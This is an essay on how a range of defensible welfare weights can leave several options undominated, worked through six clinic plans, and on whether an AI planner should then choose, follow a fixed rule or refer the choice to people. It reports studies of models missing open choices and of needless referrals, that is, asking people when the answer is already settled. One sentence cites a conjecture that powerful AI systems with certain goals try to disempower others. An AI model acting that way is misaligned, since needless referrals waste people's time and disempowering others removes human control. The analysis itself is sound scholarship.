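# When acceptable welfare weights leave several options open: should an AI decide, follow a fixed rule or ask people?

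## How a range of welfare weights can leave several options standing

A planner choosing between social options, such as two ways of spending a health budget, can compare them by adding up how well off each would leave the people it affects. Before adding, the planner multiplies each person's or group's welfare by a number called a welfare weight, which sets how much a gain to one counts against a loss to another. Often nobody can defend one exact set of weights, only a range. Some options then lose under every set of weights in the range, but several may each come out best under some set, and the calculation doesn't rank those. If the planner is an AI system, somebody has to decide whether it should then choose for itself, follow a rule that people set in advance, or ask people.

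### Why welfare needs weights

Welfare has no natural unit. Suppose a survey scores a woman's life on a scale from 0 to 10. Rescoring it from 0 to 20 doubles her contribution to any total without changing which outcomes are better for her. So anyone who adds her welfare to her neighbour's assumes a rate of exchange between the two scales, and welfare weights make that rate explicit.

The theory of rational choice gives some support to adding up people's utilities, but little help in setting the weights. The economist John Harsanyi derived the weighted sum by assuming that individuals and society all obey expected-utility theory (they rank risky prospects by their average utility) and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) points out that comparisons between people enter his result through the weights. The planner therefore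 has to get the weights from somewhere else. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) gives a different argument for adding. If people's utilities are comparable, then a planner must be a utilitarian if they meet conditions like those the economist Kenneth Arrow set for social rankings and rely on differences in utility but not on its level. Someone who thinks that levels matter, because the worst off should come first, can reject the premise that only differences count. The example below accepts that premise.

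The planner could skip the comparisons by using only each person's ranking of the options, as voting does, but this approach has two problems. Arrow proved that no method of turning every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking can respect unanimity, judge each pair only by how people rank that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Amartya Sen's Nobel lecture (1999), raises the more basic objection that votes carry no information about how much one person gains compared with what another loses, which is the information that questions of distribution depend on.

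Economists had long avoided such comparisons under the influence of Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". They relied instead on the Pareto criterion, under which one option is better than another if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The criterion cannot rank two policies when each is better for somebody, which is the usual situation in politics. Sen uses the burning of Rome to show that we can make some comparisons without knowing exactly how one person's utility compares with another's. We can accept that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, because his gain would be greater only if we gave him a weight so large that nobody would defend it.

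The mathematician Marcus Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, adds that people make rough comparisons of this kind all the time, even within one life. Someone who saves for old age is judging that the money will do more for a later self, whose mind will be somewhat different, than for the present one. He argues that rough comparisons are also enough for many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

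Welfare comparisons still remain rough. Sen notes that people who have lived with deprivation for years tend to want less and take pleasure in small things, so their reported satisfaction understates what they lack. If a health authority surveys villagers who have never had a clinic, they may well say they manage fine. The authority can correct for this by giving their answers more weight, or by measuring what they are able to do and be instead of how content they feel, but reasonable people will differ about how large the correction should be.

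### Sen's rule for a range of weights

Economists had mostly assumed that welfare was fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, set out to fill the space between. Call the welfare weights that count as defensible the admissible weights, and write W for the set of them. Let $u_i(x)$ be the welfare of person or group $i$ under option $x$, and $a_i$ the weight on that welfare. Then option $x$ is at least as good as option $y$ when

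$$\sum_i a_i\,[u_i(x) - u_i(y)] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every set of weights } a \text{ in } W.$$

The planner multiplies each party's gain or loss from having $x$ instead of $y$ by that party's weight, then adds the results. If the total is zero or more under all admissible weights, $x$ is at least as good as $y$. If the total is positive under some admissible weights and negative under others, the rule does not rank the pair.

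Pivato describes the same model as a weighted utilitarian sum in which the planner knows only that the weights lie in a convex cone. This means that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number makes no difference, so only their ratios count, and that any blend of two admissible sets of weights is also admissible. The result is a partial ordering, which may leave some pairs of options unranked but ranks more pairs than the Pareto criterion does. Sen treated the formal side in *Aggregation Quasi-Orderings* (1970), a chapter of his book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*; a quasi-ordering can also leave pairs unranked.

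The two old positions are the extremes of this model. The rule ranks every pair of options if W contains a single set of weights, but adds little to the Pareto criterion if W contains every set of positive weights. Later writers relaxed the model in other ways. *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby, 1975) lets a person's relative importance vary with the social states being compared, so that someone who feels strongly about a particular decision gets a larger say in it. The example below uses the simpler version, with the same range of weights for every comparison.

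### Six clinic plans

A health authority uses an AI system to compare six plans for its clinics. For each plan, the authority scores the weekly welfare of town residents and of countryside residents in points. A plan's overall score is $w$ times the town's points plus $1 - w$ times the countryside's, where $w$ is the town weight. After debate, the authority accepts any town weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as defensible. A town point is worth two thirds of a countryside point at 0.4 and one and a half countryside points at 0.6.

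| Plan | Town | Countryside | Score at town weight $w$ | $w$ = 0.4 | $w$ = 0.5 | $w$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 19 | 19 + 81$w$ | 51.4 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| Y | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Z | 20 | 90 | 90 − 70$w$ | 62 | 55 | 48 |
| T | 69 | 49 | 49 + 20$w$ | 57 | 59 | 61 |
| U | 0 | 100 | 100 − 100$w$ | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| V | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Rankings alone would let the authority rule out only one of the six options. From best to worst, the town ranks them X, T, Y, V, Z, U, and the countryside ranks them U, Z, Y, V, T, X. The two groups agree only in preferring Y to V, so the Pareto criterion eliminates V without any need for weights.

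U is a different matter. No other plan gives the countryside as much as 100 points, so every move away from U hurts somebody, and U is what economists call Pareto-efficient. But compare it with Z. Going from U to Z takes 10 points from the countryside and gives 20 to the town, which is an improvement as long as a town point counts for more than half a countryside point. That holds at every town weight above 1/3. The lowest admissible weight is 0.4, so Z beats U throughout the range and U goes out too. (There is a shortcut here. With two groups, the weighted difference between two plans changes in a straight line as $w$ changes, so if Z is ahead at both 0.4 and 0.6 it is ahead everywhere in between.)

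None of the remaining plans, X, Y and Z, can be eliminated. If the authority moves from Y to Z, the town loses 40 points and the countryside gains 30, which is an improvement only if $w$ is below 3/7, or about 0.429. If it moves from Y to X, the town gains 40 points and the countryside loses 41, which is an improvement only if $w$ is above 41/81, or about 0.506. Z is therefore the best plan at the low end of the range, Y in the middle and X at the top, and the authority has no ground for preferring one part of the range to another.

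T is never the best plan, because Y beats it at every weight below 0.55 and X beats it at every weight above about 0.492. But no other plan beats T across the whole range of admissible weights. T beats Y above 0.55, X below about 0.492, and Z above about 0.456, so replacing T with any one of them would be worse at some admissible weight.

An option is undominated if no single rival beats it under every admissible weight. T, X, Y and Z are all undominated. A stricter test would keep only the plans that are best under at least one admissible weight, which would rule out T and leave the other three. A planner who knew the exact weight would never choose T, but one who knows only the range may value a plan that comes fairly close to the best at most weights. Near $w$ = 0.506, T falls short of the best plan by less than a point.

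T remains undominated because the authority has to choose one whole plan. If it could run X one week in four and Y in the other three, the weekly average would be 70 points for the town and 49.75 for the countryside, which is better than T for both groups. That mixture would be a new option, and it would dominate T. Without it, four plans remain, and choosing among them is an open choice, meaning a choice among two or more undominated options.

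How many plans are left open depends heavily on W. If the town weight can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, five plans survive, all but V. If it is fixed at exactly 0.5, Y wins by half a point over X. Y also beats every rival throughout the range from 0.43 to 0.50, so an authority that could defend that range would not need an exact weight to settle the choice. This fits the claim in Sen's lecture that rather limited comparability is quite often adequate for a definite social decision. Because the result depends on the range, whoever sets its ends can favour a plan.

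### Why an open choice is not a tie

The fact that neither X nor Y beats the other doesn't make them equally good, so it doesn't justify tossing a coin as if they were. The small-improvement test shows why. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, illustrates it with dessert. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream then makes the pie tastier than it was. If the original pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, the improved pie would have to be tastier than the sorbet. But you may find that it still isn't, which means the original two weren't equally tasty.

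Chang credits the first version of the argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974, and notes that Leonard Savage had used related premises twenty years earlier as a behavioural test for telling preference from indifference. She also insists that the improvement be in the respect under comparison. Adding a cash payment to the pie would change what is being compared.

The clinic plans pass the test easily. Adding one point for each group to Y gives a new plan that yields (61, 61) and is better than Y for everybody. The new plan still does not beat X throughout the range, because X stays ahead at every weight above about 0.519. Y would need more than 7.6 extra points for each group to beat X at every admissible weight. By contrast, if the authority were sure that the town weight was 0.5, a plan yielding (80, 40) would tie with Y at 60 points, and one extra point for either group would break the tie.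 Under a range of weights, two plans can tie in Sen's sense only if they give each group exactly the same welfare.

The small-improvement test rules out a tie between X and Y, but it can't show whether neither plan is better or the authority just doesn't know which one is. In Chang's dessert case the chooser already knows everything relevant, since nobody else can correct her about what tastes better to her right now. The health authority is in a weaker position, because there may be a single correct town weight, say 0.55, that nobody has discovered. At that weight X scores 63.55 and really is better than Y, but the calculation over the whole range would still pass the test.

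Software can easily fail to distinguish a gap from a tie. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) describes the standard planner in a self-driving car, which combines safety, comfort, progress and other aims into one weighted score and picks the trajectory with the best score. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgement. A clinic planner built the same way, with the town weight at 0.5, would return Y, and its output would not show that X had lost by half a point under a weight someone picked for convenience.

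The usual alternative is to have the software list every Pareto-efficient option. Wang objects that such a list mixes options that are equally good with options that are not, and even with options that are plainly worse. The list would include U, for example. He concludes that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices at all. A system that holds W as a range and compares the plans pair by pair does better, since it can report that X and Y are unranked rather than tied. But it relies on people to supply the range, and its report is no better than that range.

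A related loss happens earlier, in training. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the data developers use to align AI systems with human values generally comes from people who had to state a preference between two alternatives and could not say they were unable to compare them. The paper calls this procedure flawed from the start. That seems too strong for the many comparisons people find easy, but the worry is fair for cases like X and Y, where a forced answer would be recorded as if it were a real preference.

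### Where the gap comes from

The authority's range may be this wide for several different reasons. The authority may lack facts, such as how much a nearby clinic matters to someone an hour's drive from a doctor, in which case a good survey might narrow the range. Its members, or the public, may disagree about the right weights even when they have all the facts. The idea of one group's welfare counting as much as another's may be vague, with no sharp boundary that would make 0.506 correct and 0.507 a mistake. X and Y may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds between them. Or they may be on a par, Chang's term for options that can be compared although neither is better and they are not equally good.

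More than one of these explanations may apply, and philosophers dispute which accounts for the hard cases. Chang argues for parity. Wang reports that most philosophers in the field think such choices are hard because of the values involved, not the chooser's ignorance, while a minority attributes the difficulty entirely to ignorance. The word "incommensurable" can also cause confusion, because Wang applies it to any two options when neither is better and they are not equal. Chang reserves it for things that lack a common unit of measurement, and such things can often be ranked easily.

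People can also disagree about how much a society should dislike inequality, rather than about the weights of groups. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, build an incomplete ranking from a set of functions for evaluating welfare, and interpret the set as this kind of disagreement. In the clinic case, people who strongly dislike inequality would lean towards Y, the only remaining option that treats both groups alike, and they might do so whatever they thought of the town weight. Either kind of disagreement leaves the AI with much the same problem, but the reason the ranking is incomplete affects whether the AI may settle the choice itself.

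*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes the general problem. A society agrees on some comparisons and not on others, so an AI system can follow only the partial ordering that the agreement yields and has no instructions beyond it. In some areas, people may agree that the system's operator is free to choose, as a company is free to design its own products. In others, any choice will be contentious, and the paper leaves it to governance, meaning the institutions and norms by which a society settles its conflicts.

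With U and V eliminated, the health authority still has four plans, X, Y, Z and T, and there are three ways to proceed. The AI can pick one of the four itself. It can apply a tie-breaker, a rule fixed before the case arises that selects one undominated option (the term is standard, although the options here are not tied). Or it can make a referral, handing the choice to the people the plans affect or to an institution with the right to decide for them.

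## Checking that the choice is really open

Referring the choice to people takes their time, while a machine pick or a tie-breaker settles a question of value for them. So the authority should first make sure that the calculation can't settle the choice. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for AI agents. The agent should act if some option is acceptable in every admissible case. It should ask if each case has an acceptable option but no option is acceptable in all of them. If no option meets the constraints, it should propose relaxing a constraint.

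For the clinics, no plan is best throughout the range, so under the test the AI should ask. If the range were 0.43 to 0.50, the AI should go ahead with Y. If the authority required at least 65 points for each group, none of the six plans would qualify, and learning more about the weights would not change that.

### Four checks on the clinic plans

This test takes the plans, the range and the welfare estimates as given, and any of them may be wrong.

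The authority can start by checking whether better facts would remove the gap, for example by asking the members who favour 0.4 and those who favour 0.6 what finding would change their minds. A survey may be worth the money if several of them would change their minds on learning how many countryside patients skip treatment because of the drive, but it probably isn't if no finding would. Wang's example of a choice that better facts wouldn't settle is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. He would still have found the choice hard if he could have predicted exactly how each option would turn out.

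A survey also has to narrow the range in the right place. X and Y swap ranks at about 0.506, so a study that narrowed the range to 0.45–0.54 would rule out Z and T but not X or Y.

Next, the authority should look for a better plan that is not yet on the list. To settle the choice, the new plan must score well enough at both ends of the range: more than 62 points at 0.4, where Z leads, and more than 67.6 at 0.6, where X leads. A plan yielding 79 for the town and 51 for the countryside would just manage it, with 62.2 and 67.8. That is ten points more in total than Y offers, so there may be no such plan. Mixing X, Y and Z won't produce one, because a mixture never scores higher than the best plan in it.

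The third check is whether somebody can give a reason for each end of the range. The low end of 0.4 might rest on Sen's point that people used to deprivation understate what they lack. If someone chose the high end of 0.6 only because it mirrors 0.4, and nobody can defend any weight above 0.5, then X and T drop out and only Y and Z remain. The authority doesn't have to defend exact values, such as 0.40 rather than 0.38, because any low end between 1/3 and 3/7, combined with any high end above 0.55, leaves the same four plans.

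The last check is whether the gap survives small changes in the welfare estimates, and it comes last because it tests the result of the other three. The two weights add up to 1, so an error of one point for each group moves a plan's score by one point. T drops out if the authority has overrated it by more than 1 point for each group. The margin is 2 points for Z, 3 for Y and 6.6 for X. If the survey is only accurate to within a couple of points, the authority can be fairly confident about X and much less so about T. Errors can also hide an option, since U would return if the authority had underrated it by more than 2 points for each group. The simulation error in lung allocation is a real example of a mistake in the inputs.

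### What a score, a frontier and entropy leave out

An AI system can do much of this arithmetic, but only if its design lets it represent a gap. Wang calls the failure to represent one the identification problem, and treats it separately from whether an AI could resolve a hard choice after finding it.

He argues that a weighted score gives every option a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. A planner that uses only such a score therefore assumes a complete ranking before it evaluates any plan.

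A Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-efficient options, requires fewer assumptions, but it doesn't distinguish hard choices from ties. Wang gives the example of a shopper choosing between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. Both bundles are on the frontier whether the shopper is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable. The frontier can also include options when the choice between them is obvious. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are each better than the other in some respect, so an algorithm that only looks for Pareto-efficient options would keep both.

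This needn't be a fault in the method. In one study that Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States, plotted the trade-offs and left the choice to the policy community. But treating every option on the frontier as equally open would be a mistake.

Measuring how undecided an AI system is does not reliably show whether a choice is open. One such measure, policy entropy, tracks how evenly the system spreads probability over its possible actions, so it is high for a 50/50 split and low for a 10/90 split. A related measure for language models, perplexity, tracks how unsure the model is of the next piece of text. Wang objects that an even split can come from missing information, or from two equally good options, as easily as from a hard choice. Entropy can presumably also be low when the choice is open. For example, if developers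 trained a clinic planner on many examples that all used a town weight of 0.5, it might put nearly all its probability on Y.

### Several scoring models instead of one

Wang proposes an ensemble as a remedy, a group of models that judge the same case. He takes the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare the permissible rankings to the members of a jury.

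To build the ensemble, developers would choose several exact, defensible sets of weights and make a scoring model from each. Every model then scores the same options. If one option scores highest in every model, the system reports a preference for it. If every model scores the options as equal, it reports indifference. If the models differ on which option scores higher, it flags the choice as hard.

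Suppose the health authority builds three models, with town weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. All three put Z ahead of U, by 2, 5 and 8 points, so there is nothing to flag. The first two score Y higher than X, but the third scores X higher. Adding a point to Y for each group doesn't end the disagreement, so the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. Ordinary ensembles usually settle such splits by a vote, whereas Wang requires unanimity. Y would win a vote by two to one, and the output would no longer show the disagreement.

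The result depends on which weights the developers include. If they used only two models, at 0.45 and 0.50, both would choose Y and the developers would not see that the choice is open. With two groups, they only need to include both ends of the range. With more groups, and a set W that has flat sides, they need a model at each corner of W.

Wang has not built or tested the system he proposes, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single score. He distinguishes it from robust optimisation, a family of methods for making decisions that hold up when some inputs are uncertain. Robust optimisation assumes that one weighting within a continuous range is correct but unknown, whereas the ensemble uses a set of separate, exact weightings and assumes that no single one is correct. A common form of robust optimisation would also settle the clinic case by picking the plan whose worst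 score is highest, which is Y, with a score of 60 at every weight.

For the clinics, a continuous range of weights and two separate models at its ends give the same result for X and Y. The important question is why the weights differ, and the ensemble can't show that. Its models would produce the same conflicting rankings if the developers had meant the weights as guesses at an unknown correct value, so Wang's objection to entropy also applies here. A flag shows the authority that the plans are unranked, but people still have to work out whether the cause is ignorance or the values themselves.

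### Objectives with gaps in them

Wang's ensemble produces a gap in the ranking by combining several complete rankings. Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that the objective itself should contain gaps or explicit uncertainty, at least when a system makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives. He starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

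The mere addition paradox is the classic example. Population A consists of very happy people. Population A+ contains the same people, slightly happier, plus a great many others whose lives are barely worth living. A+ doesn't seem worse than A. Population B contains the same people as A+, but they all have equal welfare, at a level just above that of the people added in A+. B seems at least as good as A+. But everyone in B has a life barely worth living, and many people think B is clearly worse than A. No complete and consistent ranking can fit all three judgements.

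A ranking with gaps can avoid the contradiction by leaving some pairs unranked. Eckersley's theorem shows that one gap is never enough. Suppose the system keeps the first two judgements and leaves only A and B unranked. B is at least as good as A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, so B is at least as good as A, and the pair is therefore ranked. The same reasoning works for a circle of any length, so at least two of its judgements have to become gaps, though the theorem doesn't determine which ones.

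Eckersley proves a similar result for systems that assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one judgement in the circle, so the probabilities of violating each judgement add up to at least 1. With $n$ judgements, at least one of those probabilities must be $1/n$ or more. In the example above, the system has to accept at least a one-in-three chance of violating a particular one of the three judgements.

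The clinic plans involve no such circle, and they would be unranked even without a theorem. Eckersley gives a reason to doubt that a cleverer formula will always rank all the options. He also conjectures that powerful systems with fully certain and open-ended goals will nearly always try to disempower others.

Eckersley lists six things a system could do when it reaches a gap: do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random, search for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He calls none of them ideal. For a system that uses probabilities, he suggests a more definite rule: take the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise ask people.

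In the clinic case, that rule makes the decision to ask people depend on a choice of probabilities for which the authority has no grounds. Suppose the AI must ask unless one option leads by at least ten percentage points. If every town weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely, X has a 47% chance of being best and Y a 39% chance, so the AI asks. The same range of weights can be expressed as rates of exchange, from two thirds of a countryside point per town point to one and a half. If every rate in that range is equally likely instead, X has a 57% chance and Y a 33% chance, so the AI picks X without asking anyone.

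### When written principles conflict

Developers often give AI systems written principles instead of numerical weights, and these leave the same gaps. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) examined two public datasets in which people had marked which of two chatbot responses was better or safer. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge each pair of responses against 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, conflict if two principles favour different responses, and indifference if no principle favours either.

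About 15 to 20% of the pairs showed a conflict between principles. Whoever labels such a pair has to decide which principle takes priority, and the label records only that choice.

Wang objects that conflict in this sense means only that each option is better in some respect, not that the options are incommensurable. This is the Pareto test again. U and Z would count as a conflict between the principles of helping the town and helping the countryside, although Z is better at every admissible weight. So the 15 to 20% figure is for pairs where the choice might be open, and some of them are probably easy.

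More surprisingly, even on pairs with consensus, human annotators went against it in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14 to 20% in the other, depending on what they were judging. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets it as people misreading or ignoring the principles. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what the principles required, since even a principle like rejecting cruelty takes judgement to apply. It disagreed with the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that means little because the same model had defined the consensus.

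Asking people to label the same choice more than once might help to find options they can't compare. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that people who have to choose between such options may pick one on one occasion and the other on the next. Developers who treat these reversals as noise throw away evidence that the choice was open.

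### Missed choices and needless referrals

An AI system misses an open choice when it presents one option as the only acceptable one, even though the acceptable weights leave others open. It makes a needless referral when it asks people to decide even though all the acceptable weights support the same option. Researchers have found both errors in language models.

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models miss open choices, using 345 high-stakes dilemmas. Each question described a character's values and asked whether the character would find an action acceptable, with "ambiguous" as a third option. When the character gave equal support to both sides, GPT-5 answered correctly in 24% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 51% (guessing would give 33%). When the character saw both sides but put one first, both models scored about 95%. Some other models filled their reasoning with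 phrases like "might be acceptable" and then gave a firm answer.

Kidney allocation produced a similar pattern. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked people and models which of two patients should receive a kidney and let them choose a coin flip instead. The models chose the coin flip far less often than people did. Further training on human decisions made four smaller models choose it more often, but over 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they still picked a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin flip. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) likewise found that models match human judgements where people largely agree but fail to reflect the range of views where people disagree.

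Researchers can sometimes identify the unstated rule that a model has added. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a ranking of single items and asked them to compare bundles that the ranking left unranked. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when the other bundle had twenty items, and seldom labelled this an assumption.

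In the same tests, GPT-5.2 sometimes made the opposite error and labelled two items incomparable when a chain of stated preferences determined their ranking. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini 2.5 Pro identify real gaps, but led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose it even when there was enough information to answer.

The newest model in these studies, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, erred mainly by intervening needlessly. Li and colleagues gave it 4,320 tasks, half of which called for action and half for a question or a change to the constraints. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on tasks where it should have acted, about one in seven of those tasks. The tasks stated the admissible cases, so the model never had to judge which weights were defensible, and the results therefore don't show that newer models have become good at recognising conflicts of value. Wording also affected its performance.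 In a separate set of paired tasks, spelling out what the answer had to contain raised the share of pairs that Astra got entirely right from 77% to 98%.

A missed choice can look like a good recommendation. For example, a clinic planner with its town weight fixed at 0.5 returns only Y. Rerunning the planner at both ends of the range of acceptable weights would reveal the missed choice. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents hold back when they should, counts silently picking among ambiguous options as a failure and gives credit for presenting the options and asking.

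A needless referral can look conscientious. For example, the planner might ask the board to choose between U and Z, or ask for the exact town weight when every weight in the range leads to Y. The sign of a needless referral is that every possible answer leads to the same plan.

The authority has to test for both errors together, because a planner that always asks never misses an open choice. Li and colleagues do this with matched pairs of tasks, and the authority could do the same by giving its planner the six clinic plans twice, with a different range each time. With a range of 0.40 to 0.60, the planner should report that four plans remain. With a range of 0.43 to 0.50, it should return Y without asking anyone.

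## Whether the AI may settle the choice itself

Suppose the planner has worked correctly and reported that options X, Y, Z and T remain. Letting it pick one is the quickest way to finish, and there is a good argument that the authority may let it.

### The case for a machine pick

The authority can't show that any remaining plan is worse than another. If the AI picks X, countryside residents can object that Y would have given them 41 more points. The authority can answer that Y would have given the town 40 fewer, and that the defensible weights don't determine which loss matters more. Town residents would get a similar answer if the AI picked Y. So the AI's choice wrongs nobody on the merits of the plans.

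People might do no better than an AI. The board could debate X and Y for a month and then split five to four, with the deciding vote depending on one member's mood. A machine could pick in a second, using almost no resources. At the end of *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that a robot could treat every option in a hard choice as good enough and flip a coin. They think the idea deserves a closer look but don't fully endorse it. Choosing this way would at least avoid the false precision of scoring one of two roughly equal options slightly higher.

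Letting the AI settle the choice itself seems right when the choice is small. Wang gives the example of a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, or Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. A traveller who can't rank the two can reasonably toss a coin. Tossing a coin seems wrong for Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and going to war. The choice between clinic plans is closer to the student's case, since it affects how easily people can see a doctor.

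The argument also assumes that every surviving plan is permissible, but a plan can survive merely because the board members disagree. A member who is convinced that the right town weight is 0.6 may accept that sensible colleagues favour 0.4 and still think Z falls 19.6 points short of X. If the machine picks Z, it settles a political dispute against her, and she can fairly ask why a machine should do that.

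Letting the AI choose can also go wrong when it makes more than one choice. Suppose the authority runs two districts with the same plans and the same scores, and the AI picks X for one and Z for the other. Both picks are permissible, and together they give town residents 120 points and countryside residents 109. Picking Y in both districts would have given each group 120, so the AI's choices leave the countryside 11 points worse off without benefiting the town.

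The same thing can happen over time. If the authority starts with Z, the AI may replace it with X one year, since neither plan beats the other. If the only alternative the next year is U, the AI may replace X with U for the same reason. But U is worse than Z at every admissible weight. The AI can avoid both mistakes by comparing whole combinations of plans and recording those it has passed over. But then it is no longer making isolated choices. An AI that settles on Y for every district is following a policy, and the authority ought to know about that policy.

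The board's freedom to toss a coin does not imply that an AI may pick without being asked. A board that tosses a coin has decided to leave the matter to chance, and residents can hold it to account for that decision. If the planner picks Y because of a default setting, nobody has decided to choose Y or to leave the choice to chance.

### Chang's objection to flipping a coin

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, rejects the idea that an arbitrary pick is always harmless. Banks' algorithms have determined for years who qualifies for a mortgage, and she thinks the sensible aim is to make such technology useful and safe rather than to keep machines out of decisions. She proposes designing machines that recognise when options are on a par. As Wang quotes her, the machine should then "halt its processing and await human input".

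Chang singles out parity because she holds that it is never intrinsically permissible to pick arbitrarily between options on a par. Under uncertainty, by contrast, she argues that picking arbitrarily is always permissible, because the chooser in effect faces two black boxes. It is also permissible between incomparable options, because they fall outside the scope of rational choice, and when a relevant concept is vague, because the chooser may sharpen the concept either way.

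"Intrinsically" here means on the basis of how the options relate to one another, so Chang's principle allows for outside reasons such as saving time. If a flood closed the clinics and the authority needed a plan by that night, the principle would not by itself rule out a coin toss.

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman 2021) sets out the theory behind the principle. When options are on a par, the reasons the world supplies don't settle the choice, but a person can add one. Someone torn between law and graphic design can commit to the creative side of design, and that commitment gives her a reason to choose it. A coin toss would not. Chang accepts that a person can also drift into an option, choosing it intentionally without standing behind it. Goodman thinks drifting has a moral cost when the stakes are high, and he cites Hannah Arendt on the people who went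 along with the Nazis without conviction. The comparison is a stretch for a board that approves Y without conviction. Still, it raises a problem for anyone who wants people to decide, because a board, like a machine, can choose an option without standing behind it.

Chang's principle is hard to apply to the clinics because the AI's permission to choose depends on why the plans are unranked. The AI may flip a coin between X and Y if equal weight for the two groups is a vague idea, but it must stop if X and Y are on a par. The scores are the same in both cases, so the calculation can't show which rule applies. A cautious authority would have to treat every unranked pair as possibly on a par, and the AI would then hardly ever be allowed to flip a coin.

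Chang's permission also seems too generous in cases of uncertainty. The authority still knows a good deal about the plans. If there is a correct town weight between 0.4 and 0.6, Z could be 19.6 points worse than the best plan, while T could be at most 6.6 points worse. Tossing a coin between Z and T would ignore that difference.

### Whose commitment it would be

Chang's account is most convincing when people choose for themselves. The designer will live with the career she has committed to. But a town resident who commits to X also commits countryside residents to 41 fewer points than under Y. Her sincerity gives them no reason to accept that loss, though they would have one if she, or the body she sat on, had the right to make decisions that bind them.

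Laitinen and Sahlgren compare commitments with promises, contracts and the decisions of a meeting. In each case, someone with the right authority creates a reason or duty that didn't exist before. They call this ability a normative power and argue that robots lack it, because a robot has no will or personal autonomy for others to respect. A robot may do one thing rather than another, but its choice doesn't create reasons as a promise does.

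They doubt that the designers could supply the commitment in advance. Suppose the designers make the planner always prefer Y to X. The planner then never treats the pair as a hard choice, but the gap returns as soon as the options change. Next year the authority may have an improved version of X, with five more points for each group, which the instruction about the old X doesn't cover. The new plan scores 56.4 at a weight of 0.4, below Y, and 72.6 at a weight of 0.6, above Y.

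Laitinen and Sahlgren also question whether designers are in a position to make the commitment. Only the chairperson can run a meeting, and nobody can make the meeting's decisions before it takes place. Somebody who builds a faulty voting machine can affect the result of an election without having the power that citizens exercise when they vote. Users of a robot are better placed, since they can at least commit themselves, but to make each hard choice as it arises they would have to take control of the robot in real time. A delivery robot could stop and phone its owner, but it would then be less autonomous. Where a robot affects other people, as a self-driving car does, those people should perhaps have a say too.

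This seems too pessimistic about decisions made in advance. Legislatures routinely make rules that bind future cases. Unlike the builder of the voting machine, a health authority that debates and adopts a rule for its planner has a right to do so, even though a case the rule doesn't cover will eventually come up.

Laitinen and Sahlgren have doubts about Chang's theory as well. People can use normative powers even when the choice is easy, for example by promising to do what they already had good reason to do. Promises can also conflict without either outweighing the other, so a commitment may only replace one hard choice with another.

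Laitinen and Sahlgren deny that robots have normative powers, and their argument shows that a machine's pick of X creates no new reason in favour of X. The case for letting a machine pick doesn't need such a reason, because it relies on X already being good enough. They can therefore still leave open the possibility of a coin toss.

### Goodman's hard limits

Goodman draws the broader conclusion that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices, however good the technology becomes. He argues, much as Wang does about weighted scores, that machine learning reduces every result to a single number, which can't represent parity. Such a system therefore can't resolve a choice between options on a par. Goodman contrasts this view with the goal Demis Hassabis set for DeepMind, the AI company he co-founded, which was to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else".

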